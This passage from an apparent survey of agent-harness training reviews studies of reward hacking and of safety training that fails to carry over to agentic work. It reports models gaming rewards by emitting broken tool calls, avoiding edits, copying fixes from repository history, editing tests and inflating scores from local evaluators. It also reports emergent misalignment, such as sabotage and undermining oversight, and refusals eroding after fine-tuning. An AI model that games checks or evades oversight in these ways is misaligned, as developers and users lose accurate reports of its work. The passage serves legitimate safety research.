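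This sets a limit on harness distillation, the attempt to train a model in a rich harness so that it does equally well in a plain one. Weights can absorb advice but not commands, because a command takes effect in $T_H$, the part of the harness that carries out actions. For example, one of the evolved tools restores a single file to its original version. A model that has learned to call this tool gains nothing from the habit in a harness without it, and training gave the model little reason to practise another way to restore files.

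The decision to test a repair moved out of the weights and into harness code. During the second pass, training led the model to test its repairs less and less, although it had a testing tool and the harness reminded it to use it. In response, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the tool that prepares a finished repair so that it ran the relevant tests automatically and a hook reported any failures. In trial runs, this raised the pass rate by 6.3% in relative terms. Training could weaken a habit of checking for harm in the same way, and the change would be harder to notice if the verifier checked only whether the software worked.

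These results come from one 9-billion-parameter model and one training run per arrangement, all on software repair. Larger models may already do much of what the evolved tools do.

### HarnessX and the limits of an automatic gate

HarnessAdapt-RL edits the harness while training the model. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a more general editor that can keep the weights fixed or train them too. It treats the harness as a set of components attached to eight points in the loop, such as just before a model call or just after a tool result, so it can replace one component without rewriting the others.

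In each round, the agent first attempts every task twice using the current harness. Claude Opus 4.6 then works through four stages. It condenses the logs, from about 10 million tokens to about 10,000 for one benchmark. It lists the failures and the kinds of edit not yet tried. It writes one or more edited harnesses, each with a statement of what changed and which tasks should improve. Finally, it criticises and ranks these candidates. An ordinary program makes the last decision, accepting a candidate only if the statement is complete, the code runs and no task that the agent had already solved now fails.

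With the weights fixed, this procedure improved scores for 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain over all 15 was 14.5 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B improved most, from 53.0% to 97.0% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These figures are probably too high for new tasks, because Chen, Lu and colleagues measured them on the same tasks that guided the edits and mostly took the best round of each run.

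Two further experiments also used the same recorded attempts to train the Qwen model's weights. The best score rose from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches, and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. For each task, the trainer compared attempts from different versions of the harness, much like the Cross rule that Le and colleagues studied. If a new version introduces a successful strategy, training makes the model more likely to produce the outputs that carried it out. HarnessX concludes that the model internalises strategies from earlier harnesses. This is plausible, but the paper compares joint training only with harness editing. Removing the edits after training, as HarnessAdapt-RL did, would test the conclusion more directly.

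The gate is the main safeguard, and the experiments exposed its weaknesses. In one run on customer-service tasks, the system accepted five similar edits in a row, each adding another reminder to the harness. In the next round, the critic stage flagged the pattern but approved a sixth such edit, and compliance with the service rules fell from 94.7% to 80.7%. The system took two more rounds to recover. No single edit had visibly broken a task that used to work.

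This can happen because the gate counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If an edit lowers the chance of success on one attempt from 90% to 70%, the chance that the task counts as solved falls only from $1-0.1^2 = 99\%$ to $1-0.3^2 = 91\%$. The gate will usually accept such an edit, and several of them together can greatly reduce the success rate. On GAIA, a single harness for GPT-5.4 peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and had fallen to 49.5% by the end. Keeping several versions of the harness for different groups of tasks prevented the decline and raised the score to 87.4%. A gate that looks for lost successes would be even worse at catching a rare harmful action, which might not occur in either attempt.

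HarnessX also accepted an edit that raised the score partly by satisfying the verifier without doing the intended work. This showed up in the logs one round later, and a further edit restricted the tool responsible. The system supports human approval for risky edits, but the experiments did not use it.

### Programs for memory and guidance

*MODHARNESS-RL* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searches over only two parts of the harness. A compression program controls how much of the history the model receives, and a steering program adds advice when it detects a particular failure, such as a repeated tool call. GPT-5-mini writes both, but neither calls a model when it runs.

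The compression program is chosen first. The untrained model attempts the training tasks, and GPT-5-mini reads the results and writes several candidate programs. It runs them on stored attempts to find any that delete information the task needs or that barely shorten the context. The candidates are then tested on tasks held out from training, and the best one stays fixed from then on.

The steering program changes as the model learns. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-5-mini proposes new failures to look for, each with a small program that detects it. The system can run these detectors over all attempts since the start of training and plot how often each failure occurred. If a failure is becoming rarer, the system leaves further training to correct it in the weights. If it persists, the system considers adding advice and keeps it only if it raises the score on held-out tasks. This procedure explicitly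 divides decisions between code and weights. The researchers tested it in two cases by continuing training both with and without the advice, and found that advice reduced a failure that had persisted, while a failure that was already declining kept declining without it.

In the main test, models had to locate the code responsible for a bug and were scored from 0 to 1. With a tight limit on context, Qwen3-8B scored 0.333 after reinforcement learning in a fixed harness and 0.412 with the two learned programs. With ample context, the scores were 0.403 and 0.460. Rewriting the compression program every ten steps during training lowered the tight-limit score from 0.412 to 0.279, which suggests that a model learns badly when the way its history is compressed keeps changing.

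These programs offer an alternative to summaries that only a model can produce or read. He, Zhu and colleagues compared their compression program with conventional compaction, in which GPT-5-mini rewrote the history whenever it grew too long. The program used far fewer calls to GPT-5-mini, scored higher in two of four settings, and scored at most 5% lower in the other two. It also reads the complete record at every turn, so information left out of one context can return in a later one. A reviewer could insert "leave the archive folder alone" into a hundred stored histories and see whether the program ever drops it. The researchers' own check covers information needed for the task, which may not include such a restriction. They also acknowledge that fixed programs suit structured tool results better than open conversation, where users state many of their wishes.

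### Models that write their own harness

The systems described so far use a separate model to edit the harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model in training make the edits. Its method, HASE, lets Qwen3-8B choose at each step between submitting a solution and using simple commands to read or overwrite certain harness files. Some of these files, such as prompts, stored notes and the code that selects examples, only guide the search. On some tasks, the model can also edit the local evaluator, the program that scores its solutions during training.

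At first, an edit affects only the attempt in which the model made it. The edit earns no reward by itself, so the model must still submit a solution. An edit to the guidance gets credit only if that solution scores higher than one produced under the current harness would have. At the end of each training phase, a fixed program tests the promising edits on validation examples and installs the best one for all later attempts.

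Edits to the local evaluator follow stricter rules, because a model that controls its own score could simply raise it. At the end of each phase, an outside evaluator that the model cannot change scores selected solutions. Cases where the two evaluators give different results go on a list of known errors. The model earns reward for changing the local evaluator only if the change makes it match the outside evaluator on more of those cases.

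One test asked the model to fit circles into a square without overlap, starting with an incomplete local evaluator. The model twice found solutions that the local evaluator scored highly and the outside evaluator scored at zero. The first scored 35.46 locally, while the best valid result of the whole run was about 2.64. Each disagreement led to a repair of the local evaluator, and the run's best valid result matched the best from AlphaEvolve, an earlier system for discovering algorithms. In a similar geometry problem, repairing the evaluator while the weights stayed fixed brought the best valid score to 0.0219. The repaired code could reject invalid solutions, but the model had to learn to find better valid ones, and continuing to train the weights brought the score to 0.0361.

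HASE also improved the guidance alone. On a test of matching symptoms to diseases, Qwen3-8B scored 59.4% with five examples. It scored 87.0% with the harness it developed, which selected more relevant examples. That was about the same as the score of a 120-billion-parameter model in a harness that Claude Code wrote.

The outside evaluator makes the arrangement workable, but Luo and colleagues consult it only between phases, so the trainer can reward invalid solutions for a whole phase before anyone corrects the score. The repair to the code takes effect at once and leaves a change that people can inspect, but what the model learned from the false score stays in the weights until later training counteracts it. Even when the local evaluator agrees with the outside one on the known errors, it can be wrong about the next solution, as the second failure in the circle test showed.

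Ornith-1.0 applies the same idea to a released model. Willison (2026), in *Ornith-1.0*, noted in June that it was DeepReinforce's first model release. According to NeuronFeed, in each training step the model proposes a harness for the task and then solves the task within it, and the reward applies to both stages. NeuronFeed also mentions a fixed outer boundary as one defence against reward hacking. *Ornith-1.0-35B*, the description of one version by its developer, ornith-ai, reports scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, of 64.2 in the Terminus-2 harness and 62.8 in Claude Code. Qwen3.5-35B scored 41.4 and 38.9. Ornith did not write either harness, so much of its advantage must lie in the weights. The description doesn't compare Ornith with a model trained in a fixed harness, so it is unclear how much writing harnesses during training contributed. Its successor, Ornith-1.5,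 also proposes its own training tasks, according to CodeKK's *Ornith-1*.

### Who reads the generated code

Generated harness code is readable, but that helps only if somebody reads it, and the amount of code varies greatly between systems. A full HarnessAdapt-RL run has at most ten rounds of tool and hook changes, so one engineer could review them all. A model that wrote a new harness for every attempt in a run as large as LEGO-RL's would produce nearly 65,000 harnesses. People could check only a sample and would have to rely on fixed outer limits for the rest.

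Reviewers also need to know what the automatic gates select for. HarnessAdapt-RL accepts a change if it raises either the pass rate or the share of attempts usable for training, and lowers neither. It rejected a hook that prompted the model to check its repair against the task requirements, because the hook lowered the usable share by 7.0% even though it raised the pass rate by 2.7%. No one had judged the check itself undesirable, and a later proposal that included a form of it passed. A hook that made the agent ask before running a risky command could be rejected in the same way, and the record would show only which measure it had lowered.

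*Training the Whole Agent* also suggests how a developer could keep most of the benefit of joint training and still review the code. After the search finished, the researchers froze the evolved tools and hooks and trained a fresh copy of the original model with them, using the same kind of skills. This model scored within one point of the jointly trained pair on all three benchmarks. A developer could therefore let a search find the harness, have people inspect and correct the code, and train the model for release only inside the approved version. That model would never have practised in the unreviewed harnesses, though its habits would still need testing.

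## How reward is gamed through the parts of the harness

A model that answers a single question can influence its reward only through the answer, but a model in a full harness has many more ways to do so. A parser has to accept its output before anything runs. Its actions help determine how an attempt ends, and therefore whether the trainer keeps or discards it. It can read whatever the task's builders left in the repository, and it can change files that the verifier will test. If the developer trains on live use, the model's messages also affect the person whose reaction becomes the score. A mistake in any of these parts can therefore shape the weights.

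*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how Cursor trains its Composer models on customers' reactions. It is the most useful published account of how models game reward through the harness, because it describes two of the company's own failures.

### From users' reactions to new weights in five hours

Cursor first trains its model Composer in simulated coding sessions. Jackson and colleagues say the user is the hardest part of a session to simulate, so Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current model, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because training on sessions from an older version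 could push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, describes the signals as signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an output. He adds that the model sometimes detects a simulated environment and behaves differently there, which is another reason to train on real use. But a simulated task can be attempted 16 or 128 times, while a user's request in live training gets only one attempt, which leaves no group of attempts to compare. The live signal is also noisy, each update needs a lot of data, and every bad attempt affects a customer. Cursor therefore uses live training only to improve a model that is already good.

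In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, live training of Composer 1.5 raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller figures are.

### Why a broken tool call paid

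Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, much as LEGO-RL discards attempts that fail for reasons unrelated to the model. But Cursor's model, Composer, writes its own tool calls, so it could cause an example to be discarded. It began to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

Ordinary weight updates could produce the broken calls without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. In an invented example, a good outcome scores 1, a bad one scores 0, and the trainer subtracts an average score of 0.6. The table shows the average result of each choice.

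| Request | Valid attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90% of attempts succeed) | +0.3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Hard (30% of attempts succeed) | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 |

On the hard request, a broken call beats an honest attempt as long as the trainer discards it. The update never strengthens the broken call directly, since a discarded example has no effect on the weights. It weakens the valid attempts, and because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, the outputs that training leaves alone become more likely. If the model chooses only between these two options, makes a valid attempt with probability $q$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the log-odds of a valid attempt change on average in proportion to

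$$q(1-q)(p-0.6)\ \text{ with discarding},\qquad q(1-q)\,p\ \text{ with broken calls counted as failures}.$$

The first expression is negative when $p$ is below 0.6. The second is never negative, so even a poor attempt is better than a broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by including the broken calls as negative examples.

A trainer can safely discard an attempt only if the model could not have caused the problem. LEGO-RL mostly follows this rule, since attempts that run out of turns or tokens keep their scores. However, it discards attempts that exceed a limit on elapsed time, which was the main reason for exclusion in its Claude Code run. A model can get an attempt discarded this way by running slow commands, though Du and colleagues don't report that their model exploited this.

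Counting a broken call as a failure still gives a weak signal if the model recovers and finishes the task. KwaiKAT subtracts a penalty for faulty calls whatever the final result. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more targeted method for the next model. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the trainer inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's probabilities with the hint in place. It then trains the model, without the hint, towards those probabilities for that turn only.

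### Questions in place of edits

The second failure was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward came from scoring its edits. A risky edit could lower the reward, but a clarifying question contained no code to score, so Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. In the invented numbers above, asking about the hard request gives a reward of 0, while editing gives −0.3.

Unlike a broken tool call, a question is sometimes useful, and Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask one when a request is ambiguous. They attribute its habit of asking instead of editing to a quirk in the reward function that meant the incentive "never reverses", and write that editing rates would have fallen steeply if they had left it alone.

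They do not say what the quirk was, but a moving average would be enough to cause such a slide. If edits succeed 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the time on four equal groups of requests, the average is 60%. Edits in the last two groups score below that, so the model learns to ask questions instead. Once it stops making those edits, the average for the remaining ones rises to 80%, and the 70% edits now fall below it too. The model ends up editing only in response to the easiest quarter of requests.

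Cursor caught the decline in the editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it, but its account doesn't include the new formula. A flat penalty on questions would also discourage useful ones. Scoring each question by the edit that eventually followed would be fairer, but the trainer would have to wait for the rest of the conversation.

In the imaginary case, the edits' success rate rises from 60% to 90% while the model does a quarter of the editing. This hack could therefore improve a measure such as the share of edits that stay in the code. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's 2.28%, but the figure would be easier to interpret alongside the number of edits made.

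### What the task builders left behind

Simulated training has no user to exploit, but a model can still exploit information left behind in its tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, Composer has to rebuild it, and the program's tests determine the reward. According to Cursor, the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it reconstructed an outside library's interface from compiled code. Cursor found both cases with monitoring agents. The reward was supposed to reinforce rebuilding the feature, but in these cases it reinforced searching for leftover information.

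Many tasks come from real bugs that somebody has already fixed, so a repository's history can contain the whole answer. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin of Poolside's evaluation team, reports that one training run's score on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar rise on other benchmarks. The agent had been finding reference solutions in the project history, and after the team removed them it found other sources. Telling the model not to cheat reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

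Composer 2.5 also depended on fixes it could find in the project history or online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 74.7% to 54.0% when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the largest drop on that benchmark among the models tested. A copied fix passes the same tests as an original one, so a verifier that only runs tests rewards both equally.

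Du and colleagues audited LEGO-RL for such problems and listed six, three caused by the agent and three by the environment. The rates below are from before they installed the defences.

| Problem | Caused by | How often | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the repository's history | Agent | 4.6–20.5% | Show only one saved version; restore the rest for grading |
| Downloading the reference fix | Agent | 1.9% | A firewall the agent cannot change |
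| Editing test files | Agent | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading; undo edits to test files |
| Grader applies the reference fix itself | Environment | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
| Grader needs the network | Environment | Not measured | Package everything it needs in advance |
| Repository only partly built | Environment | Not measured | Report a set-up failure, not a score of 0 |

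The first and third rates probably overstate cheating, since programmers also read a project's history and edit its tests for legitimate reasons. Du and colleagues give no rates from after they added the defences, so the audit shows how common the problems were but not how well the defences work. They say the defences cover the failures they observed and may not stop others.

Closing a leak also does not remove a habit the model has already learned. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak, and nearly every model still tried to recover them. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. This fits the payoff table, in which a workaround is worth most when an honest attempt is likely to fail. Gui argues that the models learned the shortcut in leaky training environments, which is plausible, but testing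 finished models cannot establish where they learned it.

More tests may not help much either. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that makes cheating on programming problems easy, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model judge was very good at detecting clear cases and that adding hidden tests brought only a minimal improvement. KwaiKAT applies this kind of judgement to its training data, removing or down-weighting passing attempts that rely on hard-coded answers or altered tests. But a judge whose verdict affects the reward is one more part of the system that the model can exploit, and Adams and colleagues note that their judge catches only the kinds of cheating they already know about.

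### Wrong rewards that nobody earned by cheating

A reward can also be wrong because the environment is broken. While KwaiKAT was developing KAT-Coder-V2, the predecessor of the model discussed earlier, training crashed often and progressed slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. An audit of early attempts then found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

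KwaiKAT's training had two main kinds of fault. Disks filled with the large files needed to start each sandbox, and the resulting timeouts spoiled 6% to 7% of attempts. Incorrect system settings made some verifiers return wrong results, which effectively reversed the reward on another 6% to 7% of samples. In the worst cases, a single error left the model with empty results for about 40 steps. KwaiKAT cleared the disks earlier and corrected the settings, which brought each of the two main faults below 1% and the overall error rate below 2%. Training then collapsed about a tenth as often.

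Random faults do less to steer a model than cheating does. If a fault reverses the reward with the same probability $f$ on every attempt, an approach that really succeeds with probability $p$ earns an average reward of

$$p(1-f)+(1-p)f=f+(1-2f)\,p.$$

With $f$ at 6.5%, the difference in reward between a good approach and a bad one shrinks by 13%, but the good one still gets more. The extra noise can still do real damage in a small group. If all eight attempts at a task fail and a fault marks one as a success, that attempt gets the full advantage of +2.65. But if LEGO-RL's grader applies the reference fix itself, all eight attempts pass and the model learns nothing from the task.

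The distinction no longer holds when the model's behaviour affects how often a fault occurs. Counting timeouts as failures favours short attempts, as a turn limit does, even though the model has not cheated. If the trainer discards timed-out attempts instead, the model can escape hard tasks by timing out, as Composer could by making broken calls.

The symptoms can also look alike. In one failed LEGO-RL run, the model stopped making valid tool calls and wrote its commands as ordinary text. Unlike Composer, it did not benefit, and its average reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050. Du and colleagues ruled out sandbox failures as the cause and interpreted the pattern as a general breakdown of the model's behaviour.

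### What users notice

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives the model more to exploit, but argue that reward hacking is also "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object when it isn't, which alerts developers to each hack.

The argument works best for failures that users run into right away. Poolside noticed its problem only because a benchmark score looked too good, whereas a Cursor user whose program still crashes can complain at once. Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

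Cursor's own two cases give the claim less support. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the complaints could not affect the reward. Cursor found the surplus of questions by monitoring the model. Users' reactions correct a model only if the pipeline records them and scores them sensibly, and the model was exploiting that pipeline. Jackson and colleagues write that climbing the reward leads to a better model "by definition" if the reward truly captures what users want, but in both cases it did not.

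Other faults never lead the user to complain. In the page-count example, if the model changed the test instead of the program, the user would see `1 passed` and might well keep the edit, which would then count in the model's favour. A security hole may go unnoticed for months, or may harm only the user's customers. Live training would reward these edits like any others, and a confident message from the model could make the reward more likely by preventing a dissatisfied reply.

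Cursor's checks before each release might catch some of this, but the only test suite Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, which the company built from its engineers' coding sessions. The short cycle also leaves little time for slow checks. If a flaw takes a week to appear, Cursor could have updated the weights more than thirty times by then.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result. They think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer. Users should be able to tell more clearly whether a new feature works, but those who see only the final result are less likely to spot a weakened test among several hundred changed lines.

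## Whether safety training given in conversation holds when the model acts

Developers reward models for finishing tasks, but they also train them to decline harmful requests, be honest and respect a user's limits. Much of this safety training has taken the form of conversation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the exercises meant to make Anthropic's Claude 4 models harmless were chats without tools.

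Training in one kind of context affects a model's behaviour in another only to the extent that the network processes the two similarly. Suppose a user wants to hide a data breach from an auditor. In a chat, the request is nearly the whole context, and the model has learned to refuse such requests. In a harness, the user might ask the agent to tidy the access logs before an audit. By the time the model has seen what the logs contain, its context holds thousands of lines of file listings and command output. In task training, the next step in such contexts was nearly always another command, so the model will refuse only if what it learned in chat carries over.

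Experiments with fixed weights have shown that models that refuse a request in chat often still carry it out through tool calls. Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity associated with refusing in their five models. The pattern was weaker in four of the models when the context included tools, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the pattern to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call. The weaker pattern therefore explains only part of the failure.

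A model can even act on a request and refuse it in the same reply. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a model that sent out a search and then declined the request in writing. In a small pilot for the same paper, fine-tuning on 80 written refusals made some models less likely to start such searches but did not work reliably in others. Recent commercial models have the problem too. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests that include images when it had no tools, and 18.1% when it had them.

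### Repaired in chat but not in agentic work

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a model first learns to cheat at coding and then receives chat-style safety training. They used reinforcement learning to train models in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where a model could earn reward by hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) that the models learned what hacks existed either from descriptions in the prompt or by first training on synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts, that mentioned them.

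Once the models hacked regularly, they also misbehaved in ways that training had never rewarded. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) lists cooperating with malicious actors, sabotaging safety research and trying to undermine oversight. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misaligned behaviour disappeared from the chat-like tests. In agentic tests, part of a suite that included realistic Claude Code sessions, up to 70% of the misaligned behaviour remained. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 40% of runs on such a test could still misbehave in 28% after the training, and a developer who tested only conversations would see no misbehaviour.

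Three remedies worked. Developers can prevent the model from learning to hack, make the safety training more diverse, or use inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the prompt during reinforcement learning saying that hacking is acceptable in this exercise. With inoculation, the model still learns to hack but is less likely to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the added line breaks an association between cheating and bad character that the model learned from earlier training text. Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started to use it in training Claude, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

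Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments, which used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, show how chat data can hide misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions but to 22.3% when the prompt resembled the coding data. When they trained the model on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 conversations, the rate on prompts resembling the coding data fell to 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate on ordinary questions, but the result shows that chat training can also repair behaviour in coding contexts, at least in a small experiment.

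### Attempts to reproduce the result

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the first part of the work with four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families, using programming-contest problems with three known hacks. All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, even though it also told the models not to use them. With synthetic documents alone, only the Olmo models learned to hack.

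Broad misalignment was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues average six tests into one score, which reached 12.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained with the documents. Most of that score came from one test, in which a trading assistant can frame a colleague for misconduct. The model framed the colleague in 65% of runs and scored 5.5% or lower on every other test. The larger Olmo model scored about 6%. GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed when the prompt described the hacks, and inoculation had no clear benefit.

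In another experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b by reinforcement learning alone on a wide range of hackable coding tasks, without telling them that any hacks existed. Both models learned to hack and also hacked in some unfamiliar environments. Yet their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before the training. Both models can still become broadly misaligned, as they do when trained to imitate insecure code.

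Jose and Stastny got a result closer to Anthropic's. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the possible hacks in the prompt. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, and inoculation prompting kept it near the level of models that never hacked. They also tried to inoculate the model in advance with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this view when questioned and defended it in debate, but after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

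One possible reason the results vary is how the model learns about the hacks. A model that is given a description of them has a concept of cheating before it cheats, whereas a model that finds each hack by trial may learn only a set of useful tricks. This would fit the near-zero scores of Kimi and GPT-OSS-120b. But when the same researchers later added a stern warning that hacking was a sign of a misaligned model, continued training still did not make the models misaligned.

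The number of hacks may matter too. A model that learns a few tricks that work everywhere could develop a general habit of cheating, while one that learns varied, task-specific tricks could develop separate skills. The starting model may also matter, since GPT-OSS-120B showed little misalignment in two independent experiments. The graders differ as well. Golechha and colleagues replaced the original ones, which had marked confused or meaningless answers from small models as misaligned, with a stricter one that looks for clear bad intent, so their percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's or with Jose and Stastny's.

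Judging by these experiments, reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, but whether it does appears to depend on the model and the set-up. None of the experiments then gave the hacking models safety training in chat, so they do not test Anthropic's finding about repair. The figure of up to 70% still comes only from one laboratory's models.

### Refusal after training on harmless tasks

A model can lose some of its caution without learning to cheat. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned five models on recorded examples of harmless agent work, either browsing the web or writing code. They then gave the models harmful tasks of the same kind. The table shows the shares of these tasks that each model carried out and refused, before and after fine-tuning.

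| Model and type of work | Carried out, before | Carried out, after | Refused, before | Refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8% | 61.9% | 31.8% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0% | 54.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3% | 57.1% | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.4% | 66.1% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.3% | 72.4% | 13.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3% | 86.0% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
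| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.2% | 77.8% | 19.9% | 3.2% |

Every model carried out more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but part of the increase comes from greater skill. Before fine-tuning, the three web agents completed only 2% to 5% of ordinary web tasks, so they probably failed at some harmful tasks because they were incompetent. Refusals, which are a better measure of willingness, fell for all five models in coding. In web browsing, they fell for Llama but rose slightly for the other two models, which had refused almost nothing before.

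Hahm and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned Llama could still refuse. Before fine-tuning, its refusals of harmful web tasks always began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave much higher probability to opening words that start an action. When the researchers made every reply begin with "I can't", the fine-tuned model refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Opening phrases found by an automatic search restored many refusals with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. A harness could add such a phrase without further training.

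Fine-tuning a model may make it less safe as an agent, even if the training examples have been filtered. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios where an agent could leak confidential information. Fine-tuning on harmless tool-use examples raised the rate of leaking from 4.6% to 15.5%. Examples from an adversarial data set raised it to about 24%, whether or not the researchers had filtered them.

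These studies trained models through imitation. Yang, Padarha and colleagues found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) that reinforcement learning can produce a less visible change. They rewarded Qwen and Llama models for answering factual questions using a search tool. In ordinary use, the trained models refused harmful requests as firmly as before, with Qwen's refusal score at 91.8 before training and 92.5 after. A Qwen model asked about money laundering, for example, would search for its legal consequences instead. But a simple test could make the trained models search for harmful material far more readily than the originals, with the safety score of their queries up to about 69% lower.

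Yang and colleagues attribute the change to the reward. Queries that closely match the question usually find the answer, so training favours them, but a query that closely matches a harmful question is itself harmful. The group-relative method explained earlier reduced safety more than an older algorithm did, possibly because it gives the same credit to every token in a successful attempt. Yang and colleagues then penalised queries when the model's internal activity moved in a direction associated with harmful searches. This restored search safety to its original level without reducing accuracy, even though all the training questions were harmless.

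### Safety learned while acting

An agent can also do harm while carrying out a legitimate request. Plaut studied such cases in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), using ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks. One language model acts as the agent, a second simulates its tools, and a third scores the attempt's safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but does not give the new dose.

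Plaut found that four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters were unsafe from the start, even though their developers had already given them safety training. Plaut had expected them to behave safely at first and become less safe with training for helpfulness. The models usually acted at the first opportunity without gathering the information they needed. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a metformin dose of 1,500 mg and changed the patient's record. On one evaluator's scale, the four models scored between 1.39 and 1.74 for safety, compared with 2.62 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

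Plaut therefore trained the models for safety within ToolEmu before training them for helpfulness. The training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares two recorded attempts at the same task and raises the probability of the higher-scoring one relative to the other. After the safety stage, Qwen asked the user to confirm the dose instead of guessing.

To measure how much of this survived, let $S_{\text{s}}$ be a model's safety score after safety training alone, $S_{\text{h}}$ its score after helpfulness training alone, and $S_{\text{sh}}$ its score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Persistence is then

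$$P=\frac{S_{\text{sh}}-S_{\text{h}}}{S_{\text{s}}-S_{\text{h}}}.$$

If the three scores were 2.5, 1.3 and 2.3, $P$ would be $1.0/1.2$, or about 83%. A value of 100% means the later training did no damage, and 0% means it erased the earlier gain. Plaut found an average of 84%, with individual results from 64% to 105%. When safety training came second, it erased nearly all the gain in helpfulness, leaving 11% in one set of runs and 4% in the other.

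One likely reason safety survived here, when it eroded in the studies by Hahm and Yang, is that Plaut's helpfulness training gave the models little incentive to be unsafe. Among the recorded attempts, helpfulness and safety scores were almost unrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$), so the more helpful attempt in a pair was not usually the more dangerous one. By contrast, when a question was harmful, Yang's search reward favoured the unsafe queries. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to erode safety. Both stages used DPO in the same simulated environment, so the experiment does not show whether safety would survive long reinforcement learning through a commercial harness, or a move to another harness.

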